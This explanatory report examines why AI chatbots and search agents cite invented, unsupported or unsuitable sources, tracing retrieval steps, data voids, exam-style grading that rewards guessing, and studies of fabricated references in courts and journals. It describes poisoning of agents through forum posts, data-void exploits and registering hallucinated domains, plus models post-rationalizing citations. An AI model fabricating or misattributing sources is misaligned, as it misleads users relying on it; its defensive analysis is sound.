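# Why AI models cite untrustworthy sources, and how deceivers exploit it

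## How an AI answer comes to carry a source

AI chatbots and AI search tools such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity often attach sources to their answers, as a link after a sentence, a numbered reference or a list of pages at the end. A large language model writes the answers, using what it has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. A model that also searches the web, reads some of the results and writes an answer with links is called a search-augmented model. A deep-research agent does the same on a larger scale, running many searches for one question and writing a long report with citations.

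Some of the sources cited in AI answers do not exist. Others exist but do not support the sentence they are cited for. Others do support it but come from people nobody should rely on for that question, some of whom planted the page. To see how this happens, suppose a traveller's flight with Aldermere Air, an invented airline, is cancelled, and she asks a chatbot which number to call for a refund. This is an ordinary question, and scammers do target people who ask it. It has one right answer, which only the airline can settle, and she will probably call whatever number the chatbot gives her.

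### Sources from memory and sources from a search

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviews 134 papers on text generation with sources and sorts the methods by where the source comes from. In the parametric approach, the model writes the citation from its parameters, the numbers adjusted in training that store what it retains of its training text. In the non-parametric approach, the system retrieves outside documents when it answers. The non-parametric approach dominates both the research (126 cases against 25) and current systems.

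A model that cites from memory has nothing to look the reference up in, so it relies on what it has learned about the form references take. A court case has two names and a number, and an airline's web address usually starts with the airline's name and often ends in something like "contact" or "refunds". The model can continue such a pattern whether or not the thing exists, so it may well give the traveller a plausible address for a refunds page that Aldermere never made. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court sanctioned a New York attorney for filing a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had made up (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*).

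A model with a search tool may still make up web addresses. Rao and colleagues tested the addresses that ten search-equipped systems had cited and looked up each dead one in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. None of the dead addresses from four OpenAI models, versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with search, had an archived copy. This suggests the models made up those addresses, but each model had at most a few dozen dead links, and the researchers could not see inside the systems. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, logged 22,315 addresses cited by a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano with web search, and the model's own searches had returned every one of them. Perhaps the newer product only lets the model link to pages it has fetched, but other tools may not work that way.

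### From question to linked answer

Engineers call the search route retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system fetches documents first, then writes from them. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. The system rewrites the question into search queries, a search engine returns candidate pages, a ranking program scores them, and a language model writes a cited answer from the passages kept after scoring.

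The companies publish only general descriptions of this process, so much of the detail comes from outsiders who record what goes in and what comes out. Chen and Koudas sent 651 questions about American home internet service 13 times, up to October 2026, to two small, cheap models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. They used the interfaces that the companies offer to programmers, which for GPT-5.4 nano reveal the searches, the ranked list of pages and the final citations. The ChatGPT and Gemini consumer apps may behave differently.

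Before any of these steps, the chatbot decides whether to search. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. If it doesn't search, the traveller gets a number from memory, which could be years out of date or wrong from the start.

If it does search, it writes its own queries based on her question. OpenAI says ChatGPT typically turns the question into one or more targeted queries, looks at the results and may then send more specific ones, drawing on the user's rough location and saved memories. Google calls its version "query fan-out" in its guide *Optimizing your website for generative AI features on Google Search*. A question about a weedy lawn might produce separate searches for herbicides, for removal without chemicals and for prevention. In the logs of Chen and Koudas, ChatGPT wrote about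 four keyword-style queries per question and kept only 43% of the question's words. Between two runs of the same questions on the same day, the queries overlapped by only 2.7% and the cited pages by 15%.

So the traveller's question might become two searches, "Aldermere Air refund phone number 2026" and "Aldermere customer service cancelled flight call". Both are sensible, but neither specifies the airline's own page, and a second traveller with the same question may get different searches and a different phone number. A bad source can first enter the process at this step, because the rewritten query can end up closer to wording found on dishonest pages but not on honest ones.

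Next the search engine fetches candidate pages. ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. Of the pages it retrieved, 97% were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries, so people who know what a Google search for their topic turns up may still be wrong about what the model reads. Gemini uses Google Search, yet 93% of the pages it cited were missing too. This does not refute Google's description of its AI search features as "rooted in our core Search ranking and quality systems", because Chen and Koudas tested Gemini through the programmers' interface, not the AI summaries on Google's results page. It does mean that a page's rank in ordinary search is a poor guide to whether these models will retrieve or cite it. Retrieval also matters far more than the page's own properties. Among pages of the same website, how often ChatGPT's searches returned a page, and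 how high, explained 32% of the variation in citations, while the page's properties explained 2.8%.

Much of what a search returns is user-generated content, such as forum threads and wikis, which account holders can write or edit. Running many searches reduces its share less than one would hope. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) gave 176 questions to three open deep-research agents, and 17–23% of the URLs the agents retrieved led to user-generated content. The agents often retrieved the same few pages for different questions. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

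The problem is worst where good pages are scarce. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) call a search topic a "data void" when the available material on it is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". One of their examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas place of roughly 500 people. Search engines reported tens of thousands of results, but the first page held mostly automatically generated listings, and almost anyone who wrote about the town could have appeared alongside them. Another example is Sutherland Springs, also in Texas. After a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017, people rushed to search for the town, which few had ever looked up before, and within hours manipulators had got a false political motive for the shooting onto the first page of results.

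Aldermere could create a void without meaning to, for example by handling refunds only through a web form. There would then be no refund number for an honest page to list, and every page that appeared to answer the traveller's question would be wrong. A person who saw only a few odd-looking results might get suspicious, but a model can write an equally smooth sentence from one poor page or from twenty good ones.

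Next, the system ranks and filters the pages, commonly by cutting them into passages and scoring those. In the test system that *SAGEO Arena* (2026) describes, the ranking program scores each passage against the query on its own, so it measures how well a passage fits the question but can't detect that two passages give different numbers. Commercial systems surely use other signals too. OpenAI mentions several factors meant to surface reliable information, without listing them, and Chen and Koudas concluded that ChatGPT's ranking reflects signals they could not observe. Pages ranked higher are cited more often: ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth. Part of this gap comes from position alone. When Chen and Koudas shuffled the same eight sources, ChatGPT's model cited a source in 60% of answers if it came first and 43% if it came last,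 while Gemini's model showed no such effect.

When the model writes its answer, it may have only fragments of its sources, sometimes just the two-line snippet that a search engine shows under a result. These fragments can leave out context. If a forum user posts a false Aldermere number and the next user replies that it is a scam, the model may receive the number without the reply. Zhang and colleagues recount that Google's AI summaries once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce after picking up an 11-year-old joke from the forum site Reddit.

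Information from the model's memory also enters the answer at this point. In Chen and Koudas's data, 46% of ChatGPT's unprompted brand mentions had no cited page that named the brand. The traveller could thus receive a number from a web page and opening hours from the model's memory, in one paragraph with one link.

Attaching the links can go wrong even when the other steps work. A common method is to ask the model to add them. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) includes an instruction to use only the supplied search results and to follow every sentence with the number of a result that fully supports it. Nothing in the instruction checks whether the model complied. Other designs select the evidence first and build the answer around it, as in one of the two set-ups in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*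 (2026). Others write the answer first and then look for support.

A model may cite a different page even when it has been given the right one. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls one version of this post-rationalization, in which the model produces an answer without regard to the documents, then picks one to support it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for this with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They had the model answer from five passages, copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After they pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of an unrelated Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the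 episode. Citations moved this way for 9–15% of claims on three question sets with Wikipedia passages, and for 3% on a set with ordinary web text. A contrived test of a 7-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about the rates in today's commercial products, but it does show that a citation can follow matching words and reveal little about where the answer came from.

### Three ways a citation can fail

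In the traveller's case the failures look like this:

- The source does not exist: the answer links to an Aldermere refunds page that nobody ever made.
- The source exists but does not contain the claim: the answer gives a number and links to Aldermere's real contact page, which has only a web form.
- The source contains the claim but is not fit to settle the question: the answer gives a number and links to a forum post in which a stranger typed that number.

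A fabricated reference is a citation to something that does not exist. Fidelity is whether the cited page supports what the answer attributes to it, and suitability is whether that kind of source is credible enough for the question. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), the source of the distinction between fidelity and suitability, scored 761,495 citations from ten search-augmented models and found both failures common. It also scored whether a source's purpose fitted the question, so a sales page cited for a plain fact would fail. In total, 0.42% of citations failed on fidelity, suitability and purpose together, almost exactly the share expected if the failures were independent. A tool that checks for one failure will therefore miss most of the others.

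The three failures also differ in how hard they are to catch. A program can test whether an address opens. Checking fidelity requires comparing the page with the sentence that cites it. An unsuitable source is the hardest to catch and the most useful to a deceiver, because a reader who clicks the link will find the cited claim on the page and trust it more than before.

Whether a website is a suitable source also depends on the question. Seo and colleagues give the example of a personal blog, which may be good enough for an everyday cooking question but not for a medical one. A wrong forum post about the dose of a heart drug can do far more harm than one about freezing bread dough. Google similarly says it sets a higher bar for sources on what it calls "Your Money or Your Life" queries.

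Seo and colleagues put the idea into practice with a table that scores each pairing of ten subject areas and six publication types from 1 to 5. Panels of specialists checked the scores. This is a sensible way to grade hundreds of thousands of citations, but it is coarse. A forum thread is decent evidence of how long Aldermere took to pay other passengers and very poor evidence of its telephone number, but it gets the same score for both because both questions fall under travel. A convincing imitation of the airline's website would probably be classified as a company page.

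### Who takes advantage

One kind of exploiter publishes pages for models to find. According to Liu and colleagues, such a person needs at minimum accounts on public websites and the ability to post there like anyone else. The exploiter doesn't have to break into the AI company or tamper with its search index. This is possible because the AI company decides which websites its answers cite, while somebody else decides who may write on them. To deceive our traveller, the exploiter posts a false Aldermere number wherever strangers can post.

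Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing and placing web content so that AI answers will cite or repeat it. Many people do this without deceiving anyone. Aldermere, for example, would be doing GEO if it rewrote its contact page so that chatbots stopped getting it wrong. Some of the standard advice looks doubtful. Chen and Koudas found that pages with a block of frequently asked questions drew 18% more citations than pages without one, but the advantage vanished when they compared pages of the same website, so differences between websites seem to explain it. Google tells site owners to ignore many of these "hacks" and adds that seeking inauthentic mentions across the web "isn't as helpful as it might seem", though it has an interest in people believing that.

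Other exploiters wait for models to invent a name and then register it. Unit 42 (2026), the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this "phantom squatting" when the name is a web domain. An earlier variant, "slopsquatting", uses the names of software packages that models make up. If chatbots keep sending people to an Aldermere refund site that does not exist, a criminal can buy the address and build the site. The invented link then works, so a check that only tests whether the address opens will pass it. Security filters may pass it too because, as Unit 42 points out, a newly registered domain has no bad record.

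The remaining kind of deceiver is the chatbot's own user, who has it write falsehoods that look well sourced in order to mislead other people. The user could, for example, ask for a leaflet on passengers' rights that gives a false Aldermere refund line and cites regulations and consumer studies that do not exist. The victims read the leaflet in an email or a social media post and may never learn that a model wrote it. If the deceiver also posts it on the open web, another traveller's chatbot may find and cite it.

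## Why training and search design favour confident citation over reliable sources

Most of these deceivers depend on a chatbot that answers when it should decline. If the traveller's chatbot told her it could find no reliable refund number for Aldermere Air, the false number on the forum would never reach her. Chatbots often answer anyway, partly because of how companies train and grade them and partly because of how search engines choose pages.

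### Why models guess

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, compare the model to a student in an exam.

A student who doesn't know an answer loses nothing by guessing if wrong answers and blanks both score zero. Most tests of language models work the same way, with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting Aldermere's refund number right. A guess scores 0.1 points on average, and declining scores 0. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore one that knows just as much but answers "I don't know" when unsure, so a company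 that trains its models to do well on such tests trains them to guess. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, may score it below a passable answer that includes something made up.

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the test's instructions. With a penalty of 3 points, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 − 2.7 = −2.6 points on average, so the model does better to decline. If p is the model's chance of being right and k is the penalty, a guess scores p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). A penalty of 3 makes it worth answering only above 75% confidence, and a penalty of 9 only above 90%. (The paper's list of examples gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) They want these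 penalties in the tests that companies already compete on. They doubt that a few extra tests of hallucination would help much while a model that answers "I don't know" keeps losing points on all the others.

The same incentive applies to sources. If graders give credit for a citation without opening it, a doubtful citation scores better than none. Users may strengthen this incentive, since they tend to prefer answers with more citations.

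### Facts that appear only once

Grading may explain why models keep guessing, but Kalai and colleagues find that their errors begin in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a vast body of text. They show that the resulting "base model" would make errors even if every sentence in that text were true.

Their proof links writing to an easier task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Half the statements come from the training text and half are random errors. The base model counts a statement as valid if it would be likely enough to write it. Where it sorts badly, it must also write badly:

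error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − miscalibration

The division gives a tiny number for a question about someone's birthday, which has 364 wrong answers. Miscalibration is the gap between how often the model would write the statements it classifies as valid and how often they occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make this gap small.

Sorting true statements from false ones is hardest when the facts follow no pattern. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so a model can know the date only if it has read it. Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how much a model has never read. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, about a fifth of her future sightings will probably be of species she has never seen. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training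 text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The exact theorem lowers that minimum by about one percentage point, plus any miscalibration, for birthdays and a billion training examples.

Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which opens with the problem of references to articles that do not exist. The theory fits references well because most of their details follow no pattern. A paper's subject may give some idea of its title, but not of its year, volume or page numbers. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, without web search, all three got the title and the year wrong. ChatGPT named the right university but gave the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", which resembles the real title, *Probabilistic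 and On-line Methods in Machine Learning*.

The theorem does not imply that models will invent references to famous works, though, because those works appear in thousands of reference lists. Kalai and colleagues say that large models seldom get the title of Einstein's dissertation wrong. Most errors are therefore likely to involve obscure works, where readers are also least likely to recognise a fake reference.

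### How much guessing varies between models

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures guessing with a test called AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 hard factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software. The model must answer from memory, without search, and is instructed to answer only if it is confident. The company's measure of guessing, the hallucination rate, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer fully correctly.

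Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly, and declines or partially answers the other 20. Its rate is 20 wrong answers out of the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 50%, although only 20% of all its responses were wrong.

In October 2026 the company switched to a revised set of 3,000 questions. The figures below are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), except the November results, which are from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

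| Model and effort setting | Published | Share of questions not answered correctly on which the model guessed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum) | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (maximum) | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum) | October 2026 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | October 2026 | 4% |

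The wide differences between leading models suggest that language models can avoid guessing. Kalai and colleagues call hallucination inevitable only for base models. They point out that a program with a list of answers and a calculator could answer "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Their inequality allows for this through its miscalibration term. A model that makes no errors cannot match the frequencies of its training text, but companies need not preserve that match in the later stages of training.

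A more cautious model can also answer fewer questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that, on the older set of questions, Argon guessed on 15% of those it could not answer correctly and GPT-6 Astra on 51%, but Argon got only 50% of all questions right against Astra's 63%. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives them almost equal scores of 42 and 43. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and on a refund line it can do far more harm than no answer. A company can also reduce guessing without losing accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra guessed less often than an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rate was 92%, and was no less accurate. However, a low rate doesn't show that a model knows much. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, 1%, belonged to a tiny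 model called MiniCPM5-1B, which presumably declines almost everything it doesn't know because it knows very little.

Some of the grading has changed in the direction Kalai and colleagues wanted, though the overall index that Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes is still mostly exam-like. In that index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and not hallucinating for 5%. If a model gets half the questions right and declines the rest, a wrong guess would lower its score about as much as a right guess would raise it, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right would lower its score on average. But on HLE-Diamond, another knowledge test that counts for 10%, Artificial Analysis gives credit only for correct answers.

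### Relevance scores have no term for truth

Giving the model a search tool reduces hallucination but does not end it. As Kalai and colleagues note, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing convincing. Search also creates a different problem because search engines choose pages largely by how well they match the question.

A common way to score the match uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. To compare a question q with a page d, the search engine multiplies the first number in one list by the first number in the other, does the same for each later pair, and adds up the products:

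score = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

This sum is called a dot product. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and most have no simple meaning. But suppose there were only three, which measured how much a text is about Aldermere, refunds and phone numbers.

| Text | Aldermere | Refunds | Phone numbers | Score against the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller's question | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | |
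| Aldermere's refund page, which has only a web form | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Forum post with a false number | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

The forum post ranks highest because it is about exactly what she asked. Its score would be almost the same if the phone number were genuine, because changing a few digits barely alters what a text is about. No part of the sum measures whether anyone at Aldermere answers that phone. Whoever writes the page also controls one of the two lists, and can bring it closer to the question by writing about what people ask.

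A search company can add the website's reputation to the score as a second term, and commercial search engines do use such signals. This helps against a scammer with a brand-new site. It helps much less against the forum post, because the false number gets the benefit of the forum's reputation even though a stranger posted it. Giving reputation too much weight also ranks honest pages on little-known sites too low, which might include a small airline's website.

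### When there is no good page to find

Even a perfect scoring formula needs something good to score. Golebiewski and boyd, who gave data voids their name, describe five kinds, which Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, apply to chatbots that search the web:

- Breaking news. People search for a name before reporters have had time to publish anything reliable about it, as with Sutherland Springs.
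- Strategic new terms. Someone coins a phrase, publishes pages about it and gets other people to look it up. After mass shootings, manipulators did this with "crisis actors", a phrase for the supposed performers who play the victims.
- Outdated terms. Reputable writers stop using a term while people still search for it. Much of the newer material on "social justice" came from opponents who mocked "social justice warriors".
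- Fragmented concepts. Different words for one subject lead to different pages. In summer 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" at first returned separate sets of pages with different political slants.
- Problematic queries. The question contains a false or hateful premise that reputable sites have not addressed in those words. "Did the Holocaust happen?" once brought up pages by Holocaust deniers.

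Better searching could fill some of these voids. Plenty of good pages about the Holocaust exist, and a chatbot that rewrites the question may well find them. For a newly coined term there may be nothing else to find. Guerra and colleagues imagine a seller who invents a supplement called Ulvexa, praises it in a parents' forum and urges the others to look it up for themselves. A parent then asks a chatbot whether Ulvexa is safe for children, and every page the chatbot finds comes from the seller. The parent believes that this is independent research. (Guerra and colleagues went on to try such pages on the live web, with some success.)

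No ranking rule can help the parent if all ten pages about Ulvexa are unreliable, because ranking only changes their order. Even a program that could detect every lie would help only if it could reject all ten. The search system therefore needs a minimum standard, below which it passes nothing on, and the model has to report that it found nothing. Otherwise, it may guess from memory. Exam-style grading discourages that report, so the guessing problem and the data-void problem make each other worse.

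### Five pages from one author

Counting the pages that agree helps rule out a single mistaken or dishonest stranger only if the pages are independent. Five pages that give the same refund number may look reliable even when they all repeat one person's claim.

Suppose the number is at first as likely to be false as real, and an ordinary page is four times as likely to list it if it is real as if it is false. After one such page lists it, the odds are 4 to 1 that the number is real, or 80%. If four more people each checked the number for themselves and posted it, each page would multiply the odds by 4, bringing them to 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%.

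Now suppose one person wrote all five pages. After posting the number once, this person would post it four more times whether it was real or not. The extra pages therefore multiply the odds by 1, and the probability stays at 80%, as it was after the first page. If the author is a scammer, even 80% is far too high, because a scammer has little reason to advertise the airline's real number. In that case, the five pages together are evidence that the number is fake.

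This can go wrong even when nobody is dishonest. Five travel directories that copied the same list years ago also count as only one source, and if Aldermere has since changed its number, all five are wrong.

A system has to recognise copies before it can discount them. Identical text is easy to spot, but an author can reword a page in seconds with a chatbot and publish it under another name, and a ranking program that scores each passage separately cannot detect the connection. The model that writes the answer receives the passages together, but may treat their agreement as independent confirmation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found that a small open model's accuracy on facts it had learned fell as more simulated voices gave the same wrong answer. It would be better to check how each source could have obtained the number. The airline's own page and the phone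 bill of a passenger who got through are independent evidence, but two directories may have copied the number from the same source.

### From theory to products

These arguments are not enough to calculate how often ChatGPT or Gemini cites a bad source. The theorem about once-seen facts sets a minimum error rate for base models, while the public uses models that have had much more training and often have a search tool. AA-Omniscience tests those later models, but without search and on deliberately difficult questions, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is not the error rate a ChatGPT user should expect.

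A design decision can also prevent an error that the theory predicts. By the exam argument alone, an unsure model should make up web addresses, but it can't if the product only lets it link to pages it has fetched, as may be the case with GPT-5.4 nano. This rule doesn't make the pages reliable, so users are more likely to be given a real but unreliable page than an invented address.

The arithmetic shows that exam-style grading rewards guessing, but whether it causes the guessing is harder to settle, because outsiders mostly don't know how much weight the companies give those tests in training. The gap between Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra could come from penalties for wrong answers or from something else in how Google and OpenAI train their models. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model, penalising wrong answers in only one of them.

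Outsiders also can't tell how much weight a search product gives to a site's reputation, or whether it groups pages by author before counting them. The theory of data voids doesn't show how many real questions fall into one. For a term like Ulvexa, that number depends on how many people hear about it in a forum and decide to ask.

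## How often models invent references and web addresses, and who exploits it

If exam-style grading teaches models to guess, they should invent references when asked for ones they haven't learned, and do so more often on obscure subjects. Researchers can easily test both predictions by asking a model for references and checking whether each paper or court case exists. In these tests, the share of invented references ranges from almost zero to 98%, depending on the model, the subject, and whether the model could search the web.

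### References from memory

The best figures for models released in 2026 come from Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and, in April and July 2026, asked 26 models to supply it without web search. In 55% of about 24,500 answers, the title matched no paper in any of four large indexes. The rate was 98% for Ministral 3B, a very small model, and 35% for the five models released in 2026. The newest of those five came out in May, so the test does not cover GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4.

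Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10%, mainly because it declined 52% of the requests. When it answered, it invented 21% of its references. Kalai and colleagues want models to decline when unsure, but among the other 25 models, only Claude Haiku 4.5 declined at all often (15%).

This test was harder than an ordinary request because in 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was a fake that a journal had published as real. Topaz and colleagues accepted any real paper in its place, but no suitable paper may exist for some of those passages.

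Models often got the details of real papers wrong. Even when a model gave a real title and a working identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code that leads to a paper's web page), it listed the authors correctly only 52% of the time. When the list was wrong, the model had usually given the correct first author and made up the rest.

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 references from ten models, most of them small or cheap, again without search. The share of references that were invented ranged from 11% for GPT-5-mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are probably a little too high, because a second check of 75 references counted as invented found that eight were real. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5-mini did far better than GPT-4o-mini (45%), but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Claude Haiku 3.5 (49%).

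Part of the test compared two wordings of the request. Models invented 74% of the references when Naser asked for "recent and influential" work and 55% when he asked for "seminal and foundational" work. This fits the theory's prediction that models invent less about famous works. When he asked the same questions without requesting references, none of the 3,030 answers contained any.

People often ask for sources only after reading an answer, which is risky if the model had none. In December 2025, Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026) put 20 patients' questions about the skin disease rosacea to ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with search off. They then asked each chatbot for the "specific external references used". Although the chatbots had looked nothing up, they supplied 298 references in total, some of which matched no publication.

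The clearest evidence that models invent more references on obscure topics comes from Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. In June 2025 they had GPT-4o write six short literature reviews on mental disorders. It invented 35 of the 176 references, or 20%. The share was 6% for depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which researchers have studied much less. Another 64 references were real but contained errors, so 56% were invented or wrong. The abstract rounds this up to "nearly two-thirds". Six reviews from one model, since replaced, are too few to establish general rates, but the pattern fits the theory.

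Linardon and colleagues also checked where the DOIs led. GPT-4o gave DOIs for 33 of the invented references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real articles on unrelated subjects. A reader who clicked one would land on a real journal's website and might not notice that it was the wrong paper.

Some widely reported figures do not measure how often models invent references. In February 2025, researchers put 250 health questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta AI for a study that *BMJ Open* published in April 2026. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the references had an average completeness score of 40%, and no chatbot gave a fully accurate list. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* calls the 40% a median. A real paper with missing details also loses points, so the score does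 not mean that the chatbots invented the other 60%. The researchers had also designed the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation.

### What a search tool changes

Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with and without search in *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*. They asked three configurations each of ChatGPT and Gemini for papers on guidelines about 25 ear, nose and throat topics, and repeated the requests on three consecutive days. The two configurations with search did best, with ChatGPT-4.1 getting 51% of its references right and Gemini 2.5 Pro 41%.

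These scores are poor for a tool that can look things up, but most of the errors were in details. Between 0% and 26% of references were completely invented, depending on the version and the day. Some references to real papers listed extra authors, whose names seem to have come from other works on the same page. If so, search can introduce errors when a model mixes up neighbouring entries.

The most quoted test is an earlier one by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. In February 2025 its researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published that March in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok 3 got 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134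 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt 15 times and never declined to answer. 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages.

The researchers had picked excerpts whose source appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search, so the tools were failing at an easy task. But few people use a chatbot to identify a quotation, some of the publishers blocked the tools from reading their sites, and the researchers ran each query only once. The 60% figure was a good reason for caution in early 2025, but it isn't an error rate for the products people use now.

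Rao and colleagues found that 3–13% of the web addresses cited by ten systems led nowhere and had no copy in the Wayback Machine. They count these addresses as invented, though some could be real pages that the archive never saved. The rate was 10.7% for deep-research agents and 4.8% for models that ran a single search. But almost three quarters of the agents' addresses came from Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight single-search models, so long research doesn't necessarily produce more invented addresses. Another 6.6% of its links led to real pages that had since gone offline. The newer GPT-5.4 nano cited only addresses that its searches had returned, according to its logs.

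None of these counts measures how good a source is. Topaz and colleagues counted any real paper as a success, whether or not it supported the passage. Rao and colleagues' measure would count the forum post with the false Aldermere number as a valid citation because the link opens.

### Careless copying in courts and journals

Most invented references do no harm until somebody copies them into a document that other people rely on. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court cases in which AI-invented material turned up. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 decisions worldwide in late December 2025, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put it at 2,334 by 23 November 2026. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases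 in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the unfinished fourth. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools.

Some of the decline may be due to cases that Charlotin hasn't found yet. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. The database held only about 712 at the end of 2025, so if the quarterly figures go by the date of the case, he must have found some 230 of the older ones later. He will presumably find more for 2026 as well. He also thinks people overrate the problem: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Nobody knows how many filings people now write with AI, so it's hard to say what share contain such errors.

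Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, though more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. This points to carelessness, because an invented case is a poor way to fool a judge. The other side can look it up in seconds, and courts punish people who file them. A real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to catch, because somebody has to read it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17–33%. Those rates include false statements about real cases.

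Invented references are still becoming more common in research papers. An audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, led by Topaz and published in *The Lancet* in 2026, found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. In one article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were invented.

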